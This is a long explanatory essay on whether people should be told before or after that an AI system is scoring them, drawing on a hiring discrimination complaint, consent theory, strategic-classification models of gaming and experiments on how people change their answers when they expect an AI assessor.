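# Should people be told before or after that an AI system is evaluating them?

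## What can be disclosed, and what each moment allows

Employers, shops and campaigners now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score job interviews, negotiate prices and change people's minds. Disclosure means telling the people affected about the AI. It can come before the encounter (advance notice), after the encounter or the decision (later notice), or never. Advance notice lets people refuse, prepare or ask for help, but it may also lead them to change their behavior to suit the AI, so that a score reflects less of what it should measure. Later notice avoids that problem, but it comes too late for people to refuse.

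A dispute in Colorado shows why the timing of disclosure matters. In June 2024 the software company Intuit invited one of its seasonal workers, D.K., to a video interview for a promotion. D.K. is Pawnee and Deaf, and speaks with a deaf accent. The interview ran on Hirevue's platform, which records applicants' answers and can score them automatically. According to the *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) that the American Civil Liberties Union brought on her behalf, the invitation explained only the question formats and time limits. It did not mention accommodations, which are changes to an assessment that let a disabled person show the ability being tested. D.K. already knew the platform, so she asked beforehand for a human captioner. Intuit replied that the software had subtitles. When she opened the interview, she found no subtitle option and used her browser's automatic captions to get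 through about a dozen video questions. She received an automated rejection in August and an email in September advising her to "practice active listening". In October she asked for her personnel file and received very little of it. These are allegations, and the complaint's claim that an AI scored her answers is an inference.

Suppose an AI did evaluate D.K. If Intuit tells her a week ahead, she can ask what the software does with her speech, book a captioner, ask for a human judge or withdraw. She managed part of this only because she had worked at the company for years and knew whom to email. An outsider with the same invitation would have had little reason to ask.

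If she learns of the AI on the opening screen, she has fewer options. Hirevue tells corporate buyers that candidates see a consent statement before every AI-scored assessment and can opt out, in which case a recruiter rates their answers with the same rubric. So she can still refuse the AI, but she has no time to find a captioner. If she learns only after the rejection, she can ask which answers lowered her score, compare the transcript with what she said, and contest the result. If nobody ever tells her, she has only a form letter and will probably conclude that she interviewed badly.

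### Timing and content

What to tell people and when to tell them are separate choices. An employer can announce the AI a month ahead and never reveal what it scores, or say nothing until the rejection and then send the whole scoring sheet. Identity disclosure means telling people that the assessor, or the other party, is an AI. Criteria disclosure covers what an assessment measures or how it is scored, and purpose disclosure covers what the AI is trying to achieve, such as a sale. People who argue about advance notice often have different kinds of disclosure in mind. Those who fear that it will spoil the test tend to mean criteria, while those who call it a basic courtesy tend to mean identity.

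Telling people only that an AI will evaluate them can lead them to prepare for the wrong thing. Hirevue's software once scored facial expressions, but the company later dropped this, as SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reported. An applicant told only that AI is involved might spend her week practising facial expressions that are no longer scored. Hirevue now states that its interview scoring uses only the transcript of what candidates say and ignores accent. This is useful to most applicants, but even an accurate account of the scoring can omit a fact that a particular applicant needs. For D.K., the missing fact was that software must first turn her speech into text, and the ACLU argues that errors at that step carry through to the score.

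| | Identity: an AI is involved | Criteria: what it measures, how it scores | Purpose: what it is trying to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Days before** | Refuse, ask for a human, ask about accommodations | Practise the right skill, spot a barrier, or game the score | Stay away, set a price limit, read the other side |
| **At the start** | Refuse, if the screen offers a way out | Adjust answers on the spot | Discount what the AI says |
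| **After the outcome** | Ask for a human review | Check the result against the rules and challenge it | Reconsider the purchase or the opinion |

### Gaming, and why it matters mainly in assessment

Interview software observes a candidate's words and infers competence from them. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) bases its definition of gaming on the gap between what is observed and what is inferred: a person games an assessment when she deliberately changes what it observes without changing the quality it is supposed to measure. In the paper's everyday example, data from a fitness tracker are used to estimate someone's health. He games the estimate if he straps the tracker to his dog and watches television, because the estimate improves but his health does not. Taking up regular exercise is not gaming, because it improves both.

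The tracker also serves to explain two other terms. Criterion validity is how well a score correlates with the later outcome it should predict, in this case whether people with high step counts do turn out healthier over the following years. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. While nobody gains anything from steps, the count may predict health quite well. Offer an insurance discount for ten thousand steps a day and some of the steps will belong to dogs. The device counts as accurately as before, but its criterion validity has fallen. (How far it falls depends largely on what faking costs, which formal models of gaming make precise.)

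Readers can easily mistake other figures for criterion validity. Hirevue reports an average correlation of 0.69 between its model's interview scores and those of expert human raters. That correlation measures how closely the model's scores match the raters' scores for the same interview, not whether high scorers later do the job well.

Some strategic responses do no damage. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, describe a borrower who learns that lenders look at late payments and starts paying on time. Her motive is strategic, but she has probably become a better risk. They also describe responses that correct an algorithm by fooling it, as when job applicants change their names on a form to get round a bias in the system. D.K.'s situation is somewhat similar. If she slows her speech to suit the transcription software, she changes what the assessment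 observes and not her ability to manage people. That is gaming by the bare definition, but her score becomes more accurate. An accommodation works in much the same way. An employer's reasonable objection is to a loss of validity, which applicants who adapt to the test do not always cause.

All of this concerns an AI that assesses people. Gaming, as Cofone and Strandburg point out, depends on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the quality the decision-maker cares about. A negotiating AI is meant to reach a deal, and a persuading AI is meant to change what people believe or do. Neither normally needs people to behave as if it were not there. A tenant who discovers that the landlord's agent is a program, and holds out for a lower rent, has not distorted a measurement. A voter who learns that a chatbot is meant to win her over, and reads it more sceptically, is using the notice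 as intended. She may still dismiss a good argument, and the tenant may walk away from a fair offer. These outcomes make a decision or a bargain worse, but we can't settle how much that matters with an argument about the accuracy of tests.

The boundary is sometimes unclear. A sales agent that estimates the most a customer would pay is assessing her while it bargains, and she games the estimate if she feigns indifference. Few people would say she owes the seller candour. Bambauer and Zarsky set willingness to pay aside as a special case with its own literature.

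### What only one moment can give

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh distinguishes two ways people use information about the rules they live under. They use it looking forward, to plan and take the steps that will qualify them for what they want, and looking backward, to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These uses correspond fairly well to advance and later notice.

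Notice before an evaluation can let people refuse, prepare or ask for accommodation, but each requires more than being told that an AI system will evaluate them. To refuse, people need an alternative they can safely ask for. The ACLU states that D.K. thought of asking Intuit to waive the video interview but was afraid to, because the company had never offered that and she feared for her chances. Advance notice without an alternative would not have helped her refuse. To prepare, people need some idea of the criteria. Accommodation takes time, which is a good reason for the minimum number of days' notice that some laws set. It also requires enough detail for a disabled person to recognize a barrier before encountering it.

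Other information does not exist until the assessment is over. An employer can publish its general rules in advance, but it must wait until afterwards to identify the answer that lowered a score, provide the transcript the software used, and say whether anyone checked it. Knowing their result also gives people a reason to look at this information, since hardly anyone disputes a score before receiving it.

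Even then, a result without reasons may be of little use. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a string of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, took personality tests for them and got none of the jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest band. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, took the matter to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Vredenburgh thinks most applicants in Behm's position whose fathers are not lawyers would not have complained, because a layperson who learns their score still cannot tell whether the employer had any good reason to rely on it. She argues that people planning ahead need to know what tends to produce a good outcome under the rules, while people challenging a decision need the reasons that are supposed to justify the rules and their application.

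In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) dispute that people have a general right to an explanation, which they find often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly aimed. Their objection concerns how much explanation employers and others owe. Whatever an applicant is owed, she can get the reasons for her own result only once there is a result.

Part of the value of advance notice depends on whether people can find and correct mistakes afterward. Vredenburgh argues that planning over months or years makes sense only if one can be reasonably confident of getting mistakes corrected. An applicant who learns the criteria early and trains for them has wasted the effort if a transcription error gets her rejected and she never finds out about it.

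### Why consent cannot come afterwards

Consent is supposed to make an act permissible at the time someone does it, so an employer who explains an AI evaluation only afterwards may not make up for the silence by asking whether the applicant minds. In *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) imagines a patient who agrees to surgery on a broken nose but refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient wakes up and loves the result. He may even say that he would have agreed had he known. Sun argues that the surgeon still wronged him, because whether an act had consent cannot depend on how the person later feels about it. She is writing about consent to what others do to our bodies, but her point about timing seems to apply to interviews too.

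The best-known opposing argument is in Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009). Chwang agrees that gladness is not consent. If a prankster throws your bag into a river and it turns out there was a poisonous scorpion inside, you can be glad and still want payment for the bag. On his view, consent requires *not minding*, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and people can take that attitude after the event as well as before it.

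Even if he is right, it would help employers very little. The applicants whose agreement matters most are the ones the software rejected, and they are the least likely to say that they do not mind. Even if they did say so, it would not give them back the choice of a human interviewer.

Existing practice is mostly consistent with Sun's view. *It's Good to Be Autonomous* describes the criminal law's "total rejection of retrospective consent". *Honesty in Human Subject Research* also rejects it for studies that deceive participants. Such studies usually end with a debriefing, in which researchers reveal what they concealed, deal with any distress, justify the deception and let people withdraw their data. Withdrawal comes closest to undoing what was done. An employer could do something similar by discarding the AI's score and having a person judge the recording, though this would be a remedy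 rather than consent.

A better reply is to ask for consent in general terms beforehand and supply the details later. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* calls the research version "authorized deception", in which volunteers learn, before deciding whether to take part, that some of what the researchers tell them will be misleading. The consent form for one drug study warned that some information might be inaccurate. A hiring version could be milder and involve no falsehood. The employer would tell applicants beforehand that an AI will score the interview and that the scoring rules will follow with the result. Applicants could still refuse, and they would know less about how to tailor their answers to the scoring.

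*Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* lists the drawbacks of telling participants that something is being hidden. They will try to guess what it is, with unpredictable effects on their behaviour, and some will be anxious. Different people also object to different details, and researchers may be unable to find out who objects to what without revealing those details. This last problem is the most serious one in hiring, because an employer cannot know which applicants would object to the transcription step.

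Before giving general consent, people therefore have to be told whatever they need to refuse or ask for an accommodation: that an AI does the scoring, what information it takes in and how it processes it, and what the alternative is. The exact weights can be disclosed later. Cofone and Strandburg stress that disclosure can be partial, and that a list of factors without their weights will often give people too little information to game the system. Banks and credit bureaus already publish such lists. Some employers may not need to withhold even the weights. Hirevue's *Artificial Intelligence + Hiring* lists the idea that there are tricks to game its AI interview under "myths", and an employer who believes this can't justify secrecy with the usual argument that candidates would game the system.

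How much disclosure can wait until after the evaluation also depends on the stakes. People need to know more before surgery than before a haircut, as Sun observes, and a promotion falls somewhere between the two. An applicant who dislikes the terms of an interview may have to give up the job, whereas a volunteer in a study can usually go home and lose little. The applicant's general consent therefore counts for much less than a volunteer's, unless the employer also offers her a human assessor.

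## Theory: when advance notice leads people to game an assessment

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could in theory pick its pupils by counting the books at home. Parents who knew this could buy books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use this example in *Strategic Classification* to introduce what has become the standard model of gaming. They conclude that an assessor need not lose much accuracy when people know exactly how it will judge them and respond as selfishly as they can, provided it knows how much money or effort faking takes.

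The model is a game with two moves. First, the assessor publishes a rule for accepting and rejecting people. Then each person sees the rule and decides whether to change the features it uses. Changing them takes effort or money, so people do it only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and acceptance is worth that much to them. The assessor wants to accept the people who deserved it on their original features. It can work out how people will respond to a rule, so it can choose one that accounts for this.

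### A pass mark of 70

Suppose an AI scores interviews out of 100, and applicants whose true score is 70 or more can do the job. Passing is worth 10 to each applicant, and each faked point costs 2, perhaps in evenings spent memorizing impressive phrases. The employer announces a pass mark of 70. Nobody will pay more than 10 to pass, so nobody fakes more than 5 points. An applicant truly at 67 fakes 3 points, pays 6 and comes out 4 ahead. Everyone from 65 up passes, including people between 65 and 70 who can't do the job. (Someone at exactly 65 only breaks even. Hardt and colleagues assume that such people stay put, but nothing here depends on it.)

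An employer that expects this can raise the pass mark to 75. Applicants who would honestly score 70 can still pass by faking five points, but those below 70 would have to fake more than passing is worth to them. The employer still passes exactly the people it wanted, even though it published the rule and many applicants faked.

Hardt and colleagues' method generalizes this shift. It works for what they call separable costs, where the difficulty of a change depends on the gap between a value assigned to the person's starting point and a value assigned to where she ends up. Given enough examples of people whose true quality the assessor knows, the method can get arbitrarily close to the best accuracy possible under gaming. For costs in general, they prove that even getting near the best rule is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative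 Prediction* (2026) adds that even a locally best rule is hard to find.

They also tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and its assumed costs of gaming were somewhat wrong. But the researchers simulated the spammers' responses and call their own cost figures "rather arbitrary". Employers seldom know what it costs applicants to fake a higher score, although researchers in Kenya estimated such costs for phone users.

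### Who pays for the higher mark

When the mark was 70, an applicant whose true score was 72 passed without faking. With the mark at 75, she has to fake 3 points and spend 6 to get the result she deserved anyway. If she refuses to fake on principle, she fails. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to pass. If qualified applicants are spread evenly between 70 and 100, a sixth of them fall between 70 and 75 and need to spend 5 on average, so raising the mark increases the burden from zero to about 0.83 per qualified applicant.

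Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate under gaming than the unshifted one also increases the burden, as long as looking better always takes more effort and looking worse takes none. The assessor can still choose a pass mark in between. A mark of 72 cuts the burden to about 0.13 but lets in unqualified people from 67 up. Milli and colleagues think institutions that weighed accuracy and burden properly would usually choose such a compromise.

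So far, faking a point has taken everyone the same effort. Now suppose it takes some applicants 5 units of effort, because they work two jobs or have no friend in the industry to coach them. These applicants can fake only 2 points, so with the pass mark at 75, those whose true scores are between 70 and 73 fail, although they can do the job.

| Pass mark | Who passes at 2 a point | Who passes at 5 a point | Mistakes |
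|---|---|---|---|
| **70** | From 65 | From 68 | Admits unqualified people from both groups |
| **72** | From 67 | From 70 | Admits unqualified people who fake cheaply |
| **75** | From 70 | From 73 | Rejects qualified people who fake at high cost |

When one group can fake more easily than another, no single pass mark is right for both, and an employer usually can't set separate ones. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove a general version of this in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. Even an assessor that knows how hard faking is for each group will tend to admit some unqualified people from the group that fakes more easily and turn away some qualified people from the other.

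Hu and colleagues show that helping the second group, say with free coaching, can backfire. Suppose an employer minds rejecting good applicants more than admitting bad ones, and so sets the pass mark at 72. It then pays half of the second group's costs, which fall to 2.5 a point. That group can now fake 4 points, so the employer raises the mark to 74. An applicant from the group whose true score is 71 used to pay 5 to pass and now pays 7.5. Nobody in either group gains, and the employer makes fewer mistakes.

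### Notice and belief

So far, applicants have known that an AI is scoring them. Suppose instead that an applicant knows what an AI would reward but isn't sure that one is scoring her. She puts the chance at *p*, and faking helps only if there is an AI, because a human interviewer would ignore the memorized phrases. Faking her way to a pass is then worth 10*p* to her, so at 2 per point she will fake up to 5*p* points.

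At *p* = 0.2, the limit is 1 point. If the employer announces the AI, *p* rises to 1 and the limit rises to 5 points, so the announcement adds 4 points. But if applicants already assume that companies use AI, and *p* is 0.9, they will fake up to 4.5 points without being told, and the announcement adds only half a point. If applicants' knowledge of the scoring and the downsides of faking stay the same, notice affects faking only by raising *p*. Some people act on suspicion alone, like the academics who hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers.

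*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) adds uncertainty about the assessor's rule to the standard model. Applicants assign a probability to each rule the assessor might be using, then weigh their overall chance of passing against the effort or expense of changing. Cofone and Strandburg make the same point about disclosure law: people who can't tell whether a trick will work must discount what they would gain from it.

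It can hurt the employer if applicants think an AI is unlikely to be evaluating them. Suppose the employer has raised the pass mark to 75 because it expects everyone to fake 5 points, but it says nothing about the AI, and applicants put *p* at 0.4. They then fake at most 2 points, so those whose true scores are between 70 and 73 fail. The same people failed when faking cost 5 a point. An employer that has adjusted its test for gaming therefore has its own reason to tell everyone about the AI.

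### How later notice reaches the next applicants

Later notice keeps *p* low for the people who receive it, but they tell others about the AI. Imagine an employer that hires every spring and autumn. In spring it doesn't mention the AI beforehand, so applicants put *p* at 0.1 and fake half a point at most. After making its decisions, it tells all of them that an AI evaluated them. Some of them post about it, which gives half of the autumn applicants advance notice.

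The other autumn applicants still fake half a point at most, so the employer again has to use one pass mark for two groups. With a mark of 75, it rejects uninformed applicants whose true scores are between 70 and 74.5. With a mark of 70.5, it judges those applicants correctly but admits informed ones with true scores as low as 65.5. Telling all the autumn applicants would at least give them the same opportunity to fake.

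The employer couldn't prevent this by staying silent. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. In Germany, volunteers pooled their data to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. Cohen and colleagues assume that an employer's past use of a rule shapes what future applicants believe about it. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulates this process with applicants who report their features and the decision they received, and beliefs about the rule improve as reports come in.

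Later notice therefore protects accuracy best when the assessment happens once, or when the assessor changes it between rounds. Telling people only that an AI did the scoring reveals less that could help them or others game a later round than giving them a transcript with marks beside each answer, but that transcript is what a rejected applicant most needs to contest the result.

### When preparation is improvement

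In the pass-mark example, every extra point is fake. If the applicants between 65 and 70 instead used the notice period to get better at the job, they would truly reach 70, and the employer could leave the mark where it was. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when an assessor can get people to prepare this way.

In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. A student can study, which improves both, or cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet. The teacher sees only the two marks. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, the student cheats, because that adds more points per hour. If both count equally, she would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes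 of copying, or 80 minutes in total, to match one hour of study. She therefore does better to study, even though studying is the slower way to raise either mark alone.

This works only up to a point. If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, she can earn the same marks as an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, leaving 12 minutes to spare. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks will then get her to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of swap is the only obstacle. Some weighted sum of the marks will get people to put in the wanted effort unless they have such a swap, in which case a more elaborate formula won't help either.

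So an employer does less harm by publishing its criteria when several parts of the assessment measure the same real skill. If an AI scores only the vocabulary of interview answers, applicants will memorize vocabulary. Adding a work sample gives them a reason to practise the job instead, if practice improves both scores. Advance notice can then encourage applicants to build real skill, a benefit absent from the pass-mark example. Later notice can do this only if the applicant tries again.

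The result assumes that people have a fixed amount of effort and spend it in the best possible way, and that the assessor knows how each activity affects each mark. The assumption about the assessor is hard to meet with a new AI tool, because the buyer may not know what raises its scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumptions about applicants, allowing for people who don't fully understand the rule or how their own features affect one another.

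### How much of the test to announce

An employer that announces the test must still decide how much to say about its contents. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear studies this choice for school exams, starting with the example of police on a road. If there are many officers, the city should hide their locations, and drivers will slow down everywhere. If there are few, drivers who don't know where the officers are will risk speeding everywhere, so the city should announce the locations to at least slow traffic there.

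Exams work the same way. Suppose a course has 100 topics, the exam asks about 10 of them, and a student loses 50 points for each question she can't answer. If she doesn't know which topics will come up, she loses 5 points on average for each one she skips. If learning a topic takes effort she values at 3 points, she will learn all 100 for a secret exam but only 10 if she is told the questions. If it takes effort she values at 20 points, she will learn nothing for a secret exam but 10 topics for an announced one. So the teacher should announce the questions when the effort per topic is worth between 5 and 50 points, and keep them secret when it is worth less than 5. The working paper *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004) also covers classes where some students learn more easily than others, for which the best policy may be to narrow the syllabus without giving away the questions.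 It notes that young children usually know which ten words will be on Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may be told only the general subject of an exam.

Lazear assumes that the penalty is fixed, that learning one topic doesn't make another easier, and that all preparation is real learning rather than faking. The model also leaves out how well the exam ranks people, which is usually what an employer cares about. If a candidate gets full marks on ten announced questions, the employer learns that the candidate knows those ten things but learns little about the other ninety. The result therefore supports announcing the content of a training course more strongly than announcing the content of a hiring test.

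Jeremy Bentham made a case for deliberate vagueness in 1830, arguing that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't tell what the examiners would ask. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when this works. In its model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the worker knows which one is easier for him. The employer wants both done, but if it announces how much each task will count toward his pay, he puts too much effort into the easier one. So the employer announces two possible sets of weights and commits to choosing between them at random after he has done the work.

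A small example shows why withholding the weights can help. A candidate has ten hours to prepare for an interview with a technical part and a spoken part. An hour of technical practice adds 1.1 points and an hour of speaking practice adds 1. The employer will count one part for 80% and the other for 20%, but won't say which. If he spends all ten hours on the technical part, he scores 8.8 or 2.2, an average of 5.5. If he splits his time evenly, he scores 5.4 or 5.1, an average of 5.25. A candidate who dislikes risk will give up 0.25 points on average and prepare for both.

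Ederer and colleagues show that a vague scheme can beat a transparent one only under three conditions: the worker knows something about his own costs that the employer doesn't, he dislikes risk enough, and the employer has a real need for balanced effort. If any of these is missing, some transparent scheme does better, because workers want higher pay in return for the uncertainty. We should be more wary of vagueness in hiring, because an employer pays nothing to the applicants it rejects and so can impose the risk without bearing much of the cost.

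The worker in this model also knows that an assessment is coming, what the two tasks are, and what the possible weights are. The argument supports withholding the weights until afterwards, but it gives an employer no reason to conceal the AI.

### When people have to guess

Keeping the rule itself secret is riskier. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that designs its rule to withstand gaming but doesn't publish it, hoping applicants will guess it closely enough. The paper defines the price of opacity as the firm's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule.

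Small errors in guessing the mark can do a lot of harm. If the mark is 75, as before, but applicants believe it is 74, those truly between 70 and 74 fake just enough to reach 74, and fail. Those between 74 and 75 think they are safe, do nothing, and fail as well. The employer loses everyone between 70 and 75 over a one-point error, because people who fake stop exactly where they believe the mark to be. The harm is smaller if they believe the mark is 76. Only those between 70 and 71 give up, though everyone else below 76 fakes more than necessary.

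Secrecy can also help. If the employer had left the pass mark at 70 and applicants had believed it was 69, the unqualified ones would have raised their scores only to 69 and failed, and the employer would have sorted every applicant correctly. In this example, a wrong guess helps an employer that hasn't allowed for gaming and hurts one that has. Ghalme and colleagues also find cases where secrecy improves accuracy, but they prove that it must reduce accuracy whenever the share of people whose outcome it changes is more than twice the error rate the firm would have had with a public rule.

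They tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lender, using Hardt and colleagues' method as the firm's rule. When each simulated applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy lowered the firm's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. When each had seen 4,096, it still lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Applicants with few connections on the site did worst, because they had the fewest decisions to learn from. One would have been approved on her true details, but nearly everyone she could observe had been refused, so she changed her application and was refused too. The loan data are real, but the applicants' responses are simulated, and accuracy was measured against the platform's own risk score, not against whether borrowers repaid.

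An assessor can also release only part of the rule, which Cohen and colleagues show is sometimes more accurate than full disclosure. For example, a technology company might tell candidates to expect questions on lists and binary trees, two standard ways of organizing data. A competent programmer can revise those topics and pass, while a weak one still doesn't know enough to fake competence. The reasoning is the same as with *p*. If the effort of faking cancels out three-quarters of the benefit of passing, people will fake when they are sure of the rule but not when they are only half sure. But Cohen and colleagues assume that all applicants start with the same beliefs. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) examines how gaps between groups depend on those starting beliefs and on how noisy the released information is.

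### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that people know the rule, or at least a list of possible rules. A legal notice often tells them only that an AI is in use, which raises *p* but leaves them to guess what earns points. An applicant who practises facial expressions that the software ignores gains no points, and the test is as valid as before. But if the employer expects skilful gaming and has raised the pass mark to 75, it will reject her if her true score is 72.

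The models also hold fixed some things that the timing of a notice would change. Faking an extra point probably takes less effort with a week to prepare than with two minutes on an opening screen, so earlier notice may increase gaming even when it contains no new information. Everyone in the models takes the test, but real applicants who learn that an AI will evaluate them may withdraw, and those who withdraw may not be the weakest. The models also leave out applicants who ask for a captioner or freeze in front of the camera.

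A notice that mentions only the AI could therefore raise scores, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on what people believe an AI rewards. The models take those beliefs as given, so identifying them requires experiments.

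## Experiments on people told that an AI will assess them

People who expect an AI to assess them describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expect a human assessor. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found this across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, and they call it the AI assessment effect. The researchers usually didn't tell participants how the AI would score them, so participants had to guess, as many real applicants do.

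### What people think an AI rewards

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictional university. The researchers told half of them that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the other half that a person would. They didn't describe the task. Participants then rated analytical statements, such as "I would figure things out logically", and intuitive ones on a seven-point scale. The AI group averaged 6.00 on the analytical statements, compared with 5.59 for the other group, and 4.20 on the intuitive statements, compared with 4.82. The AI group also believed more strongly that their assessor cared about analysis more than intuition (5.79 compared with 4.19).

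The difference on the analytical statements was 0.44 standard deviations. In a sample that matched US adults on age, gender and ethnicity, it was 0.30. People who knew a lot about AI, liked it or used it every day shifted about as much as everyone else. The effect was weaker among older people, and the researchers could not detect it above about age 62.

Calling yourself logical in an imaginary application has no consequences, so a later study attached a real one. Online workers ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and the ranking decided whether they could join a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 26 if they take the bottom four, and 18 if the person shows no preference. Among 1,789 participants, the median sum was 18 with a human assessor and 16 with an algorithm,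 a real but small shift toward the analytical attributes.

The researchers also advertised for an event planner on the freelancing platform Upwork, in two versions that differed only in whether an AI or a human would assess the applications. Applicants rated themselves on a scale from strongly intuitive (1) to strongly analytical (7), averaging 4.41 when the assessor was an AI and 4.02 when it was a human. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment and the result was only just statistically significant.

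### Changing the belief

If a belief about AI causes the shift, weakening that belief should make the shift smaller. Goergen and colleagues repeated the ranking task with a third group that also expected an algorithm, and asked these people to write down why their expectations about it might be wrong. In the next experiment they went further, telling the third group that it is a misjudgment to think algorithms can't process emotion and intuition, and asking for a reason why this algorithm might focus on those qualities. In the last experiment, they told the third group that an AI would handle the first stages and a human would make the final decision, an arrangement some employers use.

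| What the third group heard or did | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Considered why they might be wrong about the AI** | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| **Considered why the AI might focus on intuition** | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| **Expected an AI first and a human decision** | 20 | 18 | 19 |

*Median total rank of the analytical attributes. Lower means more analytical.*

The first exercise removed the shift and the second reversed it, although neither told people how the algorithm scored them. A sentence or two in a notice could therefore push applicants' answers in either direction. Promising people that a human would decide reduced the shift but did not remove it.

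In all these experiments, the comparison group expected a human assessor, whereas an employer that gives no notice leaves applicants to guess. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played assessment games made by Equalture, a hiring software company that had not told them who or what would assess them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), the average guess was 4.69. Applicants who suspected more involvement by an algorithm reported adjusting their behavior slightly more.

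Applicants who are told nothing may therefore have already made part of the shift. In the last row of the table, people who expected both an AI and a human shifted about half as much as those who expected only an AI, and Equalture's applicants seem to have expected something similar. If those applicants are typical, a notice would cause perhaps half of the difference measured in these experiments. This fits the pass-mark model, in which notice increases faking only to the extent that it makes people more certain that an AI is scoring them.

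### Would different people get the job?

Another study added a group of people who described themselves without expecting to be assessed. Their average on the analytical statements was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. People adjusted their answers for either assessor, but more for the AI.

At least four days later, participants answered again for either an AI or a human assessor, assigned at random. Goergen and colleagues then imagined an employer that accepts anyone who scores above 6. They estimate that 27% of participants would pass if an AI assessed them but not if a human did, and other thresholds gave similar patterns. Some of these people might have changed their answers anyway, since few people fill in a questionnaire identically twice.

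The estimate also depends on the employer using a fixed threshold. If expecting an AI assessment added exactly 0.25 to every score, more people would pass a threshold of 6, but everyone's ranking would stay the same, so an employer hiring the top ten would hire the same ten people. Criterion validity, the correlation between scores and job performance, would also stay the same, because adding a constant does not change a correlation. It falls only if people's scores shift by different amounts for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job.

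The effect probably varies somewhat from person to person, given the difference between younger and older people. The researchers found that expecting an AI changes scores, but they did not measure job performance, so they could not tell whether the scores become worse predictors of it.

### Effort and outside help

Expecting an AI judge can also change how people work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. About half expected ChatGPT to judge the captions and the rest expected a graduate student. Everyone knew the judge would look for interesting, effortful and accurate captions. A caption earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30% of captions for the same photograph with the same kind of judge, so nobody could gain from having a more lenient judge.

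Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones than workers who expected a human grader (251 characters against 229) and took less time (85 seconds against 94). The graders disagreed about which captions were better. ChatGPT graded every caption and gave those written for it 6.05 out of 9, against 6.32 for those written for a human. Three graduate students also graded every caption and scored the ones written for ChatGPT slightly higher, at 5.07 against 4.97.

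The students gave higher marks to longer captions. Once Almog and colleagues adjusted for length, both ChatGPT and the students rated the captions written for a human higher, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. This adjustment is open to question because the expected judge affected how much people wrote, so comparing captions of equal length no longer compares randomly assigned groups.

Workers expecting ChatGPT also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign of outside help, often from an AI. If the captions were a test of writing skill, pasting would be a way of gaming it. But 26 of the 208 workers pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, so they produced roughly three-quarters of all the pasted captions. Moving a few of them from one group to the other would change the result considerably.

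The people writing for a human also seem to have misjudged what their evaluator wanted. Almog and colleagues suspect that these participants kept their captions short because they thought a person would prefer concise writing. But an extra 100 characters added about one point to the marks given by students and only half a point to those given by ChatGPT. Participants knew that captions should be "interesting, effortful and accurate", but these criteria did not specify a length.

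People may also try less hard when they expect an AI to evaluate them. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 volunteers to write messages raising money for a food bank and randomly varied whether they expected human or AI evaluation. Expecting an AI cut writing time by 36 to 40 seconds, or 12% to 14%, among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, but had no detectable effect among those who cared more. Bonus payments did not prevent the drop.

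Volunteers also thought the AI was worse at recognizing a good message, and this opinion accounted for about a quarter of the lost time. People have less reason to work on a message if they doubt that the judge will notice the effort. An employer that tells applicants an AI will assess them could therefore receive poorer work from some of them, even if none try to game it. However, applicants who want a job have more reason to make an effort than volunteers do.

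### What happens when people know the criteria

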